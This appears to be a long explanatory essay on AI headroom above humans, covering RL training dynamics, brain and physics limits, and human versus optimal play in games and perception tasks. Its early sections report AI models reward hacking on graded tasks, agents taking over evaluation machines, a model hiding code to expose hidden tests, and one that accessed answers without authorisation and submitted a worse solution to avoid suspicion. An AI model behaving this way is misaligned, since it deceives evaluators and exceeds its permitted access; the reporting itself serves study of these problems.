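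Soubki and colleagues tested this on a very small language model. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint and rewarded it only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. In different runs, the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. After 100 training steps, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Guessing among four options gives the right answer only a quarter of the time, so a model that is poor at arithmetic does better by following a hint that is right half the time. The model learned a bad habit because it lacked a skill, which is the reverse of what we would expect from Bach's theorem.

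Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A student who takes one course can do well by learning the material, but a student who takes fifty may save effort by learning what examiners like. The post's simple mathematical model assumes that thinking about the grader helps on average, and that this habit carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Under these assumptions, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start. The post warns against taking the details seriously until someone tests them. A commenter noted that arithmetic also carries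 over to many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking, so varied training should favour honest general skills as well.

The AI safety group Redwood Research argues, in a post on how training selects an AI's motivations, that the outcome also depends partly on how likely each way of thinking was before this training. The group's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that would score well in training, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

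### Same skill, different behaviour

One Anthropic experiment separates skill from disposition within a single model. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 paper in which Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most badly designed tasks they could find, many of which invited cheating. The resulting model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated on graded tasks in dozens of ways. But it did no worse than the ordinary model on ethics tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape onto the internet.

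The researchers could get the model to do these things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. It had the same knowledge and skills without these cues, so ability cannot explain the difference in its behavior. Its misbehavior depended on whether it treated the situation as a graded task. This is a problem for Bach's prediction and for the more hopeful view that a capable system will have one settled attitude to its reward.

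Training can also make cheating less common. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which the start-up Goodfire gave models math puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers however the models got them, and the models learned to look in the file almost every time. Goodfire then used signals from inside the models to penalise the impulse to cheat, and says this sharply reduced cheating. The company has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

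Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took a more direct approach, rewarding models for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of alignment tests, including in areas the training had not covered, and the improvements persisted when testers tried to undo them. This is good evidence that the same kind of training can push a model's disposition in either direction. The cause of the better scores is less clear, because a reward-seeking model would also do well on any alignment test it recognised.

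Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the method that made ChatGPT possible, is less optimistic. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano 2026), which summarises his lectures, reports his view that training produces models that seek high scores, and that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Suppose that a model cheats on 40 tasks in 100 and its developers catch 32 cases. After they penalise it, the model cheats on 30 tasks in 100 but hides it so well that they catch only 6 cases. The recorded rate of cheating has fallen by about 80%, but the true rate has fallen by only 25%.

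Greater ability also makes new kinds of cheating possible. Christiano discusses a case in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation, which a weaker system could not have done. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by the evaluation group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests that would score them. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. One model cannot establish a trend, and METR could count only the cheating it noticed. In both cases, though, the systems put considerable effort into getting a better score, unlike the idle machine that Bach imagined.

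This kind of cheating makes it harder to compare AI with people. A model that has seen the hidden tests can get a perfect score on a task it cannot do. An imperfect score may also be misleading. Højmark and colleagues describe a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

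## Whether evolution and physics leave room above the human brain

A test score that a model can fake is a poor measure of how far AI could surpass people. The human brain is a different kind of evidence, because biologists know roughly what shaped it and physicists know some of the limits on anything that computes.

### What natural selection favoured

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, so it favours better thinking only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, report that the brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. In newborns it accounts for about 60% of metabolism, so mother and child compete for nutrients. A baby's head also has to fit through a birth canal that is narrow because people walk upright. Slower development would have left more of the brain's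 growth until after birth, but a long childhood was much more dangerous for early humans than it is now.

These limits suggest that selection stopped short of the best possible brain, but they don't prove it. Bostrom and Sandberg propose a test called the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who claims a change would improve people has to explain why people haven't already evolved that way. They had drugs and genetic changes in mind, but anyone who thinks a machine could do better than a brain has to answer the same question. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer.

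Some of the conditions that limited the evolution of the human brain may have changed. A brain that used more energy would have been dangerous in a famine, but it is easy to sustain where food is plentiful, and caesarean sections have relaxed the limit that birth placed on head size. Selection may also have favoured different traits from the ones people now want. Greater mathematical ability might have done little for a hunter-gatherer's chances of raising children, but it would be useful to an engineer today.

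Finally, evolution may have been unable to make the improvement. It moves in small steps and gets stuck when every small step makes things worse. For example, a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so selection works against shrinking it, even if having none at all would be better. Other traits need more generations to evolve than humans have had. Cells are also limited to what proteins can build in water, which is why no animal has a titanium skeleton or a silicon chip.

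Evolution could not build with silicon, which seems to give machines an advantage, but Bostrom and Sandberg argue that if evolution could have reached the same result by another route, its failure to do so still needs explaining. The lack of silicon explains why no animal calculates at a billion steps a second, but not why evolution never arranged neurons to reason better than they do.

Humans are not near the limit at many modern tasks, probably because evolution never selected for skill at them. The 2025 essay *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers, which takes a few million very simple steps. A cheap smartphone can do more of these multiplications in a second than a person could in a lifetime. The essay also argues that there is no evidence people are near the limit at running a research programme, since evolution shaped them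 for things like making simple tools and getting along in groups. This claim is less certain than the one about multiplication, because research also relies on abilities that selection did favour, such as noticing patterns and guessing causes.

### When improving one ability harms another

If a small change in brain chemistry could sharpen attention or memory without drawbacks, it should have evolved long ago. Experiments with drugs suggest that there often are drawbacks. In one trial, the stimulant modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped weak performers on a word-association task and made strong performers worse. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man whose memory seemed to have no limit but who struggled to recognise faces, because every change of expression looked to him like a new pattern.

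Some of these costs come from the task and would affect any agent. Suppose that someone works on one idea at a time, gains 1 − e^(−0.6t) from an idea after t seconds, and needs T seconds to switch to another. Her average gain per second is

R(t) = (1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + T)

If switching takes five seconds, she does best by moving on after about 2.9 seconds. A drug that kept her on each idea for ten seconds would reduce her gains by more than a third, so more concentration is not always better. A machine that worked on one idea at a time would face the same trade-off, but if it could switch in one second, its best rate would be more than twice hers. With several processors, it could also pursue several ideas at once.

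Other trade-offs come from biology. A brain that devotes more tissue or energy to one ability has less for the rest, and a drug that improves alertness may also cause anxiety or unsteady hands. Most of these trade-offs don't apply to machines. A computer can store exact copies of photographs separately from a program that recognises faces, and the program gets no worse as the collection grows. Neural networks do have negative transfer, where learning one task worsens performance on another, but engineers can add capacity to a network, while the skull limits the size of a human brain.

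### Neurons and electronics

The speed and power figures below come from *Brain Efficiency*, in which the researcher Jacob Cannell compares brains with computers using hardware figures from 2021. The row on copying follows *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), in which the psychologist Thomas Griffiths compares how brains and computers learn and communicate.

| | Brain | Electronics |
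|---|---|---|
| Highest firing or clock rate | About 1,000 a second | About 1 billion a second |
| Fastest signals | About 100 metres a second | About 150 million metres a second |
| Size | Has to fit in a skull | From one chip to a building full of them |
| Power | About 10 watts | About 300 watts for one graphics chip |
| Copying what it has learned | Only through language, teaching and example | Exact copies, made directly |
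| Editing | Practice, drugs or surgery | Direct changes to the program |

Signal speed affects how large a thinking machine can usefully be. The fastest nerve signals need about a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres, roughly the width of a brain. An electrical signal covers 150 kilometres in that time. A computer 100 metres across could therefore send a message from one side to the other about 1,500 times faster than a brain can.

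Clock rate affects which methods a machine can use. People can recognise what is in a picture within 100 milliseconds to a second, which leaves the brain time for only a dozen to a hundred steps in sequence. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that evolution could never have found a method that needs 1,000 steps in a row, even one that took far less work in total. An electronic circuit can run 1,000 simple steps in about a microsecond. Cannell replied that fetching data from distant memory uses so much energy that methods that run many small steps in parallel are usually better. That is a good reason to expect most of a machine's work to run in parallel, as a brain's does, but the machine can still use a long sequence of steps where that helps.

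Copying also protects what a machine has learned. Griffiths observes that an intelligent system that can pass on its data may lose little if it is destroyed, because another copy can carry on with everything it learned.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) gives the minimum for one bit as

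E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. Before the erasure, the memory could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the total number of possible states fall, so the surroundings have to make up the difference by absorbing heat. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

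Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 97 watts, and the brain's fifth of that is roughly 20 watts. The brain therefore cannot erase more than

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second

Estimates of how much computing the brain does are far lower. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which measures computing in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). He thinks 10¹⁵ of these a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

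Carlsmith's main method, set out in his summary of the report, starts from the connections between neurons. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ of them, and an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so the connections carry about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second in total. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Scaling up from models of the retina gives 10¹² to 10²⁰, depending on the model.

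The figures 7 × 10²¹ and 10¹⁵ count different things, bit erasures and operations, so their ratio does not show that the brain is seven million times less efficient than physics allows. One operation can erase many bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and discarding them erases up to 16 bits in an ideal device, and a real circuit erases many more. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ is also an estimate of what a computer would need to do the brain's work, and the brain may do that work in a very different way. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might need fewer, and if the old bridge is made of steel, it has no bricks to count.

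### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Cannell argues that Landauer's minimum is much too low a standard for any computer that people know how to build. A bit stored with so little energy would be wrong almost half the time because of random thermal motion. A reliable bit takes about 50 times as much energy, and an ordinary computer loses all of it as heat when it erases the bit.

Moving information takes energy too. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiny segments, each of which has to pass the bit on, and calculates that moving one bit one millimetre takes at least 10 to 100 femtojoules (1 femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), close to what real chips use. For all the brain's wiring, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt. The connections between neurons use graded signals, which need many charged particles to be precise, and he puts the minimum for these at another 0.1 to 1 watt. Since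 he estimates that the brain uses 10 watts, he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a device of its size.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each part of this. A device can recover most of the energy it uses to store a bit reliably and needs to lose only Landauer's minimum. Nothing in physics requires graded signals, and an ideal digital device could multiply two 8-bit numbers using nearly 20,000 times less energy than Cannell allows. Moving a bit also has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

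A small public contest to check Cannell's claims about the brain's efficiency led to a long argument about wires. One entrant calculated that 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable, which loses about nine-tenths of the signal's power as heat, could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second using about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. That is 1/200 of the lowest figure in Cannell's range. Nobody can fit cables that thick onto a chip, but the example shows that his minimum is not a law of physics. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who organised the contest and had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, writes in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that the debate left him much more sceptical.

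*My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, by the physicist Steven Byrnes, explains why real chips nevertheless come close to Cannell's figure. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a readable signal. Chip makers use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so wires lose roughly 500,000 times more energy than they have to. Tiny voltage converters or mechanical switches could close the gap in principle. Laboratories have built early versions of some of these devices, but Byrnes does not expect them in commercial chips soon.

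Cannell replies that he meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of every bit they erase, and accepts that he should have said so more consistently. With that restriction, much of his case holds. Byrnes's own calculation for today's chips gives wire losses in the same range as Cannell's. The brain may well be hard to beat, per watt, with any technology now on sale, but it is not close to the limits set by physics.

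### Machines that use megawatts

Even if the brain were the most efficient computer possible, a machine could use more than the brain's 20 watts. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compares birds with aeroplanes. Birds fly a long way on each calorie, but fuel is cheap, and a plane is the better way to get from New York to London quickly.

A data centre that draws 20 megawatts uses a million times as much power as a brain. Even if its hardware did 1,000 times less computing per joule, it could do 1,000 times as much computing as one brain. Cooling is a problem only if the hardware has to fit inside a skull. Cannell calculates that a brain-like circuit running at a billion cycles a second would use about 10 megawatts. If it were the size of a brain, that would make it hotter than the surface of the sun. Another commenter replied that water pumped through pipes could carry away 400 megawatts.

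A better objection, from Cannell, is that extra power does not automatically make thought faster. By his estimate, a graphics chip in 2021 could perform about as many operations a second as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed for a network of that size. It would take about 1,000 chips to hold the network, and those chips could run about 1,000 copies of it at human speed. A million chips would run a million copies at the same speed. This limits how quickly one system can reach an answer on such hardware, which matters for work that must be done in order, such as following a long chain of reasoning.

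It restricts what the copies could achieve together much less. Each one would use about a kilowatt, which costs roughly $880 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A firm could power many of them for the price of one salary, though it would also have to pay for the chips. Cannell writes that the world could run billions of such systems without a dramatic increase in power production. He argues mainly against the idea that an AI could make itself vastly more efficient within days, and he denies believing that AI cannot go far beyond people.

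His analysis also leaves out the methods people use to discover new physics or make better investments, which he thinks are still improving quickly. Two computers with the same chips can achieve very different results if one runs a better program. So even if the brain's hardware were perfect, we would still know little about how much its reasoning could improve.

### Learning from little data

One clear advantage people have long had over machines is that they learn from far fewer examples. Griffiths traces this to the shortness of life. A person has less than a million hours of experience to learn from, and early humans who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, trained on about 400 billion words and word fragments. Someone speaking without a break at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to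 say that much.

Cannell estimates a person's lifetime total at no more than about 10 billion words, even at five words a second around the clock. Based on trends at the time, he expected a language model to need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance. This forecast was based on GPT-3 and is not a measurement of 2026 models.

The comparison looks different if it includes everything people see and hear. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime, 1,000 times the roughly 10¹² bits in GPT-3's training text. But people who are blind from birth learn to speak without any visual data, so sight cannot account for the whole difference.

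Another possibility is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. Griffiths suggests thinking of it as a kind of pre-training. But evolution cannot have passed on many facts, because human DNA holds well under a gigabyte of information, according to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*. People more likely inherit a good way of learning, including useful expectations about the world. If so, engineers may be able to find something similar without repeating millions of years of evolution.

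Games give a cleaner comparison, since the human and the program learn the same thing. A professional Go player might play 40,000 games in ten years of training. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned only from games against itself, played about 5 million, according to Carlsmith. Going by Cannell's description of its training, its successor, AlphaZero, needed about 4 million, or 100 times what a professional plays. Cannell himself puts the figure at 40,000, the same as a person, but he seems to have made an arithmetic mistake. He describes the training as 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which makes 400 million positions, but he counts 4 million.

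The gap varies between tasks. By 2021, the program EfficientZero could reach human level on Atari games after two hours of play, although it also practised on a huge number of simulated positions. A shortage of real examples matters less where a machine can simulate its own practice, and most where nobody can simulate more data. Griffiths gives particle physics and cosmology as examples, along with software that has to adapt to a new user before the user gives up on it. An AI that was better than people at everything would have to learn quickly in these cases too.

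People are not at the limit of fast learning either. In theory, a well-chosen yes-or-no observation can rule out half of the remaining explanations, so 20 such observations can pick out one rule from a million. Nobody can keep a million rules in mind and cross off half of those left after each observation. A computer can, and it can find the right rule this way if that rule is on its list. Choosing which rules to list is harder, and people have an advantage there because of the expectations they inherit and build up.

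## Human performance where the best possible result can be calculated

Biology and physics allow for systems much more capable than the human brain, but they can't be used to work out how far human performance on a particular task falls below the best possible. Measuring that gap requires calculating the best possible result and comparing it with what people achieve. Researchers have done this for a few games, simple judgements of size, and guesses about everyday quantities. People come very close to the best possible result on some of these tasks and fall far short of it on others.

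### Draughts and poker

The best possible result is easier to calculate in games than in other work because the rules determine who wins, though Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that games are a poor guide to other work. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that draughts (checkers in North America) is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. The researchers started from the end, listing every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, and recorded whether each was a win, a loss or a draw. Other programs searched forwards from the opening until the lines needed for the proof reached one of these 39 trillion positions. The project took 18 years, including a break of several years to wait for faster computers.

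The result is a strategy that never loses from the starting position. But if the opponent makes a losing mistake, the stored proof may not contain the moves needed to win, so a player who follows it might beat weak opponents less often than a good human does.

The best human players were close to this standard. Grandmasters had believed for decades that the game was a draw, and when the team compared its main lines with published human analysis, it found only unimportant errors in the human work. Marion Tinsley, the greatest player in the game's history, lost three games between 1950 and 1991, but his human opponents may have missed chances to beat him. In 1992 he won a title match against Chinook, the program Schaeffer's team had built, with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. Chinook did not play perfectly at the time, but it still beat him in two of the 39 games. If a perfect opponent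 had also beaten him in about 5% of games and drawn the rest, Tinsley would have scored 47%, compared with the 50% that is the most anyone can score against perfect play.

Poker is harder to solve because the players cannot see each other's cards. A good strategy has to vary its bets at random, or an opponent could work out the cards from the betting. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes a solution to the smallest version that people play competitively, which has two players and fixed bet sizes. The program, Cepheus, played against itself. For each action at each decision, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much more it would have won by taking that action instead of what it did. It then chose among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals. With a regret of 30 for calling, 10 for raising and nothing for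 folding, it would call 75% of the time and raise 25%. The researchers kept the totals from falling below zero so that an action that had looked bad could return as soon as it proved useful. After 1,579 rounds and 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers, they had a strategy very close to perfect.

They measured how close by calculating what the most damaging possible opponent would win from it. The answer was just under one thousandth of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Luck in this game has a standard deviation of about five big blinds a hand. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would get through about 61 million hands, and could reliably detect a loss only if it was larger than

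1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.001 big blinds per hand

Even a lifetime of play could not show that Cepheus has a flaw, which is why the researchers call the game "essentially" solved.

Visitors to the project's website then played more than three million hands against Cepheus. To keep luck out of the comparison, the researchers took the 821 visitors who had played at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands and measured their losses on the other half. The weakest fifth lost 225 thousandths of a big blind per hand and the strongest fifth lost 87. A player who folded every hand would lose 750. Even the strongest fifth lost more per hand than the 50 or so that a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent.

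Few of these visitors are likely to have been professionals, but an older program, Polaris, allows a rough estimate of how professionals would do against Cepheus. Polaris narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007, and a newer version narrowly won one in 2008. The two versions lose to Cepheus by 26 and 22 thousandths per hand, respectively. If the professionals were about as good as Polaris, they would have lost by a similar amount, although the matches were short and results against one opponent need not carry over to another.

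A player with even that small a loss may still have large weaknesses. The 2008 version of Polaris loses 22 thousandths per hand to Cepheus, but an opponent designed to exploit it would win 235 thousandths. Cepheus plays safely and never adapts to the other player's habits, so a player can lose to it slowly without playing well. Similarly, KataGo is strong in ordinary games of Go, but other programs found absurd ways to beat it.

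### Handicaps in chess and Go

Nobody has solved chess or Go, so the best available measure of human performance is the head start that a top player needs against a top program. In Go, this is about two stones, judging by Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 win over KataGo. In chess, the program starts without one of its pieces. Volunteers have trained special versions of Leela Chess Zero, one of the two strongest chess programs, to play from these losing positions by keeping the game complicated.

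Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event where strong club players and masters had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while the program moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 opponents at once on a home computer. The project estimates that, at this pace, the program would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2,400 (international master level) if it gives up a rook, and about 2,600 (a strong grandmaster) if it gives up a knight. Only two games in Jerusalem were at knight odds, so the second figure depends on other evidence. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports a knight-odds match in January 2025, in which the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, aged 60 and rated 2,473, beat an earlier version 4½–3½. He won the first two games by locking the pawns together, which leaves a program fewer chances to calculate.

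The best human players are rated above 2,800, so with plenty of time to think, they should beat Leela if it starts without a knight. In blitz chess, the gap between Leela and human players is much larger. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the handicap programs, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight and 9½–4½ when it started without a rook. Kaufman also offered $300 to the first titled player to win a long series in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won the prize.

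| Leela gives up | Time for the human | Human side | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 90 minutes | Jerusalem players, average rating 2,166 | 5 wins, 8 draws, 18 losses |
| Knight | 60 minutes | Joel Benjamin | Won 4½–3½ |
| Rook | 3 minutes | Hikaru Nakamura | Lost 4½–9½ |
| Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Lost 2–14 |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes | Jeffery Xiong | Won 20–14 |

The project estimates that, at rook odds, people play about 600 rating points worse with three minutes than with 90. Human headroom in chess therefore depends on the time allowed, as does the resource-limited optimum.

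These games also give a more direct measure of human error. Nobody has proved that an extra rook wins by force, but no strong player doubts it. A perfect player in Jerusalem would have won all 31 rook-odds games, but the human players won five. Each of the other 26 games must contain at least one serious mistake by a player who had more than an hour to think. The mistakes were not crude. The site that hosted the games scores each player's moves from 0 to 100% by comparing them with the choices of Stockfish, Leela's main rival. Nobody won with a score below 97%, and some players lost with 92%.

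As in Go, the handicaps give only a lower limit on the gap between human and perfect play, because engines can also misjudge positions. The Spectator shows a position that Stockfish evaluated as a nearly certain win for White, although Leela had found a defence.

### Why chess ratings have a ceiling

It may seem simpler to use ratings. Magnus Carlsen is rated about 2,830 and the best programs above 3,600, so Carlsen is nearer to the programs than to a beginner, and some people take this as a sign that he is near the limit of the game. But a rating gap measures only how often one player scores against another. In the usual Elo system, a player whose rating is D points higher has an expected score of

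E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. A gap of 200 points gives the stronger player about 76% of the points.

ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* presents co-founder Frederic Friedel's argument that Elo ratings in chess have an upper limit. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a program good enough never to lose will draw even with a perfect opponent. No player, however intelligent, could then be rated higher than that program.

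The scale is already badly compressed before that point. Suppose that a player loses a fraction m of games against a perfect opponent and draws the rest. The player's score is (1 − m)/2, and the rating gap is

D = 400 · log₁₀((1 + m)/(1 − m))

| Games lost to a perfect player | Rating gap |
|---|---|
| 99% | 920 |
| 90% | 512 |
| 50% | 191 |
| 10% | 35 |
| 1% | 3 |

A weak player who cuts losses from 99% to 90% gains about 400 points. A very strong player who cuts losses from 10% to 1% gains about 30, even though that removes nine-tenths of the remaining losses.

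Chess programs seem to have reached the bottom of this table, at least against each other. In *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, Uski ran 100-game matches between two versions of Stockfish. 98% of the games were draws, rising to 100% when the thinking time was doubled. Uski concludes that chess is solved, but two versions of one program may share the same weaknesses and never exploit them. Organisers of computer tournaments now start many games from unbalanced openings so that fewer end in draws. According to *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025), draws also became so common between leading correspondence players, who are allowed to consult programs, that the Elo system could no longer tell the players apart well.

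Ratings can also miss an improvement that everyone shares. Chess programs became much stronger in late 2020, and anyone could download them. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) found that the share of draws in slow tournament games then rose by about four percentage points. Players rated 2,000 after the pandemic drew about as often as players rated 2,144 had before it. They may have moved closer to perfect play while their ratings stayed the same, because their opponents had improved as well. (They may also just have learned safer openings from the programs.)

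A gap of 770 points therefore predicts that Carlsen would score about one point in 100 games against the best program. It doesn't measure how many of his moves a perfect player would change. Even the prediction is shaky, because people and programs earn their ratings in separate pools of opponents.

### Combining sight and touch

People look much better in studies of perception. Researchers measure how noisy the evidence in a task is and calculate how accurate an ideal observer, a model that makes the best possible use of that evidence, would be. They then compare people's accuracy with that limit.

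Suppose that a woman judges the width of a block by looking at it and by feeling it. Neither sense is biased, and their errors are independent. Her visual estimates have a variance of 4 and her estimates by touch have a variance of 1. The best way to combine them is to weight each one by the inverse of its variance, which gives sight a weight of 0.2 and touch a weight of 0.8. The variance of the combined estimate is then

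σ² = (σ₁² × σ₂²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = (4 × 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8

This is better than touch alone, so even the poorer sense is worth using. A plain average would have a variance of 1.25, which is worse than ignoring sight.

*Humans Integrate Visual and Haptic Information in a Statistically Optimal Fashion* (Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, 2002) tested whether people combine their senses in this way. Participants saw a raised ridge on a display and felt it through devices that pushed back against the thumb and finger, then judged which of two ridges was taller. Ernst and Banks first measured how precise each sense was alone, then calculated from this the ideal weight to give each sense and the ideal precision for both together. On some trials they made the seen and felt heights differ slightly, to measure how much each participant relied on each sense. As the researchers added noise to the picture, people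 relied less on sight and more on touch. Their weights and precision both came close to the calculated ideal.

The study is good evidence that people use nearly all the information their senses give them on this task. Height can still be judged more accurately, because the study's ideal observer is limited to the information from human eyes and fingers, and a cheap pair of callipers would easily beat it. How much better a machine could do therefore depends on whether it may use its own sensors.

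A brain could also be quite wrong about the reliability of its senses and still perform this task nearly ideally. If the woman gave touch a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.8, her variance would rise from 0.8 to 0.85, and her typical error would grow by only 3%.

People fall further short of the best possible result in reading. Denis Pelli, Bart Farell and Deborah Moore (2003), in *The Remarkable Inefficiency of Word Recognition*, showed people faint words hidden in visual noise. An ideal reader would combine the evidence from all the letters, so it might read a word even when none of the letters was legible on its own. People could read a word only if they could identify its letters separately. Their efficiency, which is the contrast energy an ideal reader needs divided by the energy a person needs, fell in inverse proportion to the length of the word. This was true even of very common words that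 people had been reading all their lives.

### Everyday predictions and routes drawn by eye

Joshua Tenenbaum and Griffiths, the psychologist who compared human and machine limitations, wanted a benchmark like the ideal observer for everyday guesses. For *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), they asked people to predict things such as a film's total earnings from what it had taken so far, the length of a poem from which a friend had quoted the fifth line, and how long a man of a given age would live. They collected real figures on most of these subjects and used Bayes' rule to calculate the best prediction from them.

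The right way to guess depends on the subject. Life spans cluster around an average, so the best guess for a young man is close to that average whether he is 18 or 38. Film earnings do not cluster in this way, because most films earn little and a few earn a fortune. Suppose that the frequency of films with total earnings T is proportional to T^(−γ), and that we hear about a film at a random point in its earnings. If it has taken t so far, the chance that its total will exceed y is

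(t/y)^γ

The best guess here is the one that is as likely to be too high as too low. It is the y that makes this chance one half, which is 2^(1/γ) times t. If γ is 2, a film that has taken $40 million so far should finish at about $57 million, and one that has taken $80 million should finish at about $113 million.

The participants' median answer was close to the ideal prediction for most topics. People multiplied for films and poems but not for life spans, although nobody had taught them when to multiply. They did worse on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, where their predictions followed a suitable pattern but were too high, presumably because few knew how long pharaohs reigned.

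But the middle answer of a group can be better than nearly every individual answer in it. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei (2008) showed that the results could arise even if each participant remembered only two or three films or poems, because the group would remember many. Stephan Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Michael Kalish (2009) ran an experiment in response, in which each person's guess determined their next question. Over many rounds, this reveals what someone expects about a subject, and the participants turned out to know more than a few examples. This supports the claim that individuals have good general expectations, but it does not mean that each guess is close to the optimum.

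People are also good at the travelling-salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible trips through 20 points. James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod (1996) gave people problems of 10 and 20 points on paper and found that they drew routes close to the shortest one. Later studies with more points found that the time people take grows roughly in proportion to the number of points, and that their routes are usually no more than about 10% longer than the shortest.

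A route a few per cent longer than the shortest matters little to someone running errands but a great deal to a delivery company with 10,000 vans. Computers can also prove that a route is the shortest, and by 2006 they had done so for a problem with 85,900 points. People's success also depends on how the problem is presented. On a flat page, the shortest route never crosses itself, and people can see this at a glance. If the same problem were presented as a table of train fares, they would have no such visual cue and would have to search through combinations.

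### Many small departures from the ideal

Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison (2018) argue against human optimality in *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making*, a review of experiments in which people performed worse than an ideal observer. They describe eight kinds of failure, including trading speed against accuracy badly, reporting too much or too little confidence, giving the senses the wrong weights in some tasks, and seeing illusions. They also criticize how researchers test for optimality. An ideal observer depends on assumptions about the noise, the person's expectations and the penalty for each kind of error, and researchers who find a mismatch can often change these assumptions until the person looks optimal. Rahnev and Denison prefer detailed models of what people do to judgments about whether it is optimal.

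One example is how people use background odds. If a faint signal is present on 75% of trials, someone who has to say each time whether it was there should say yes more readily than if the odds were even. People shift in that direction, but usually not far enough.

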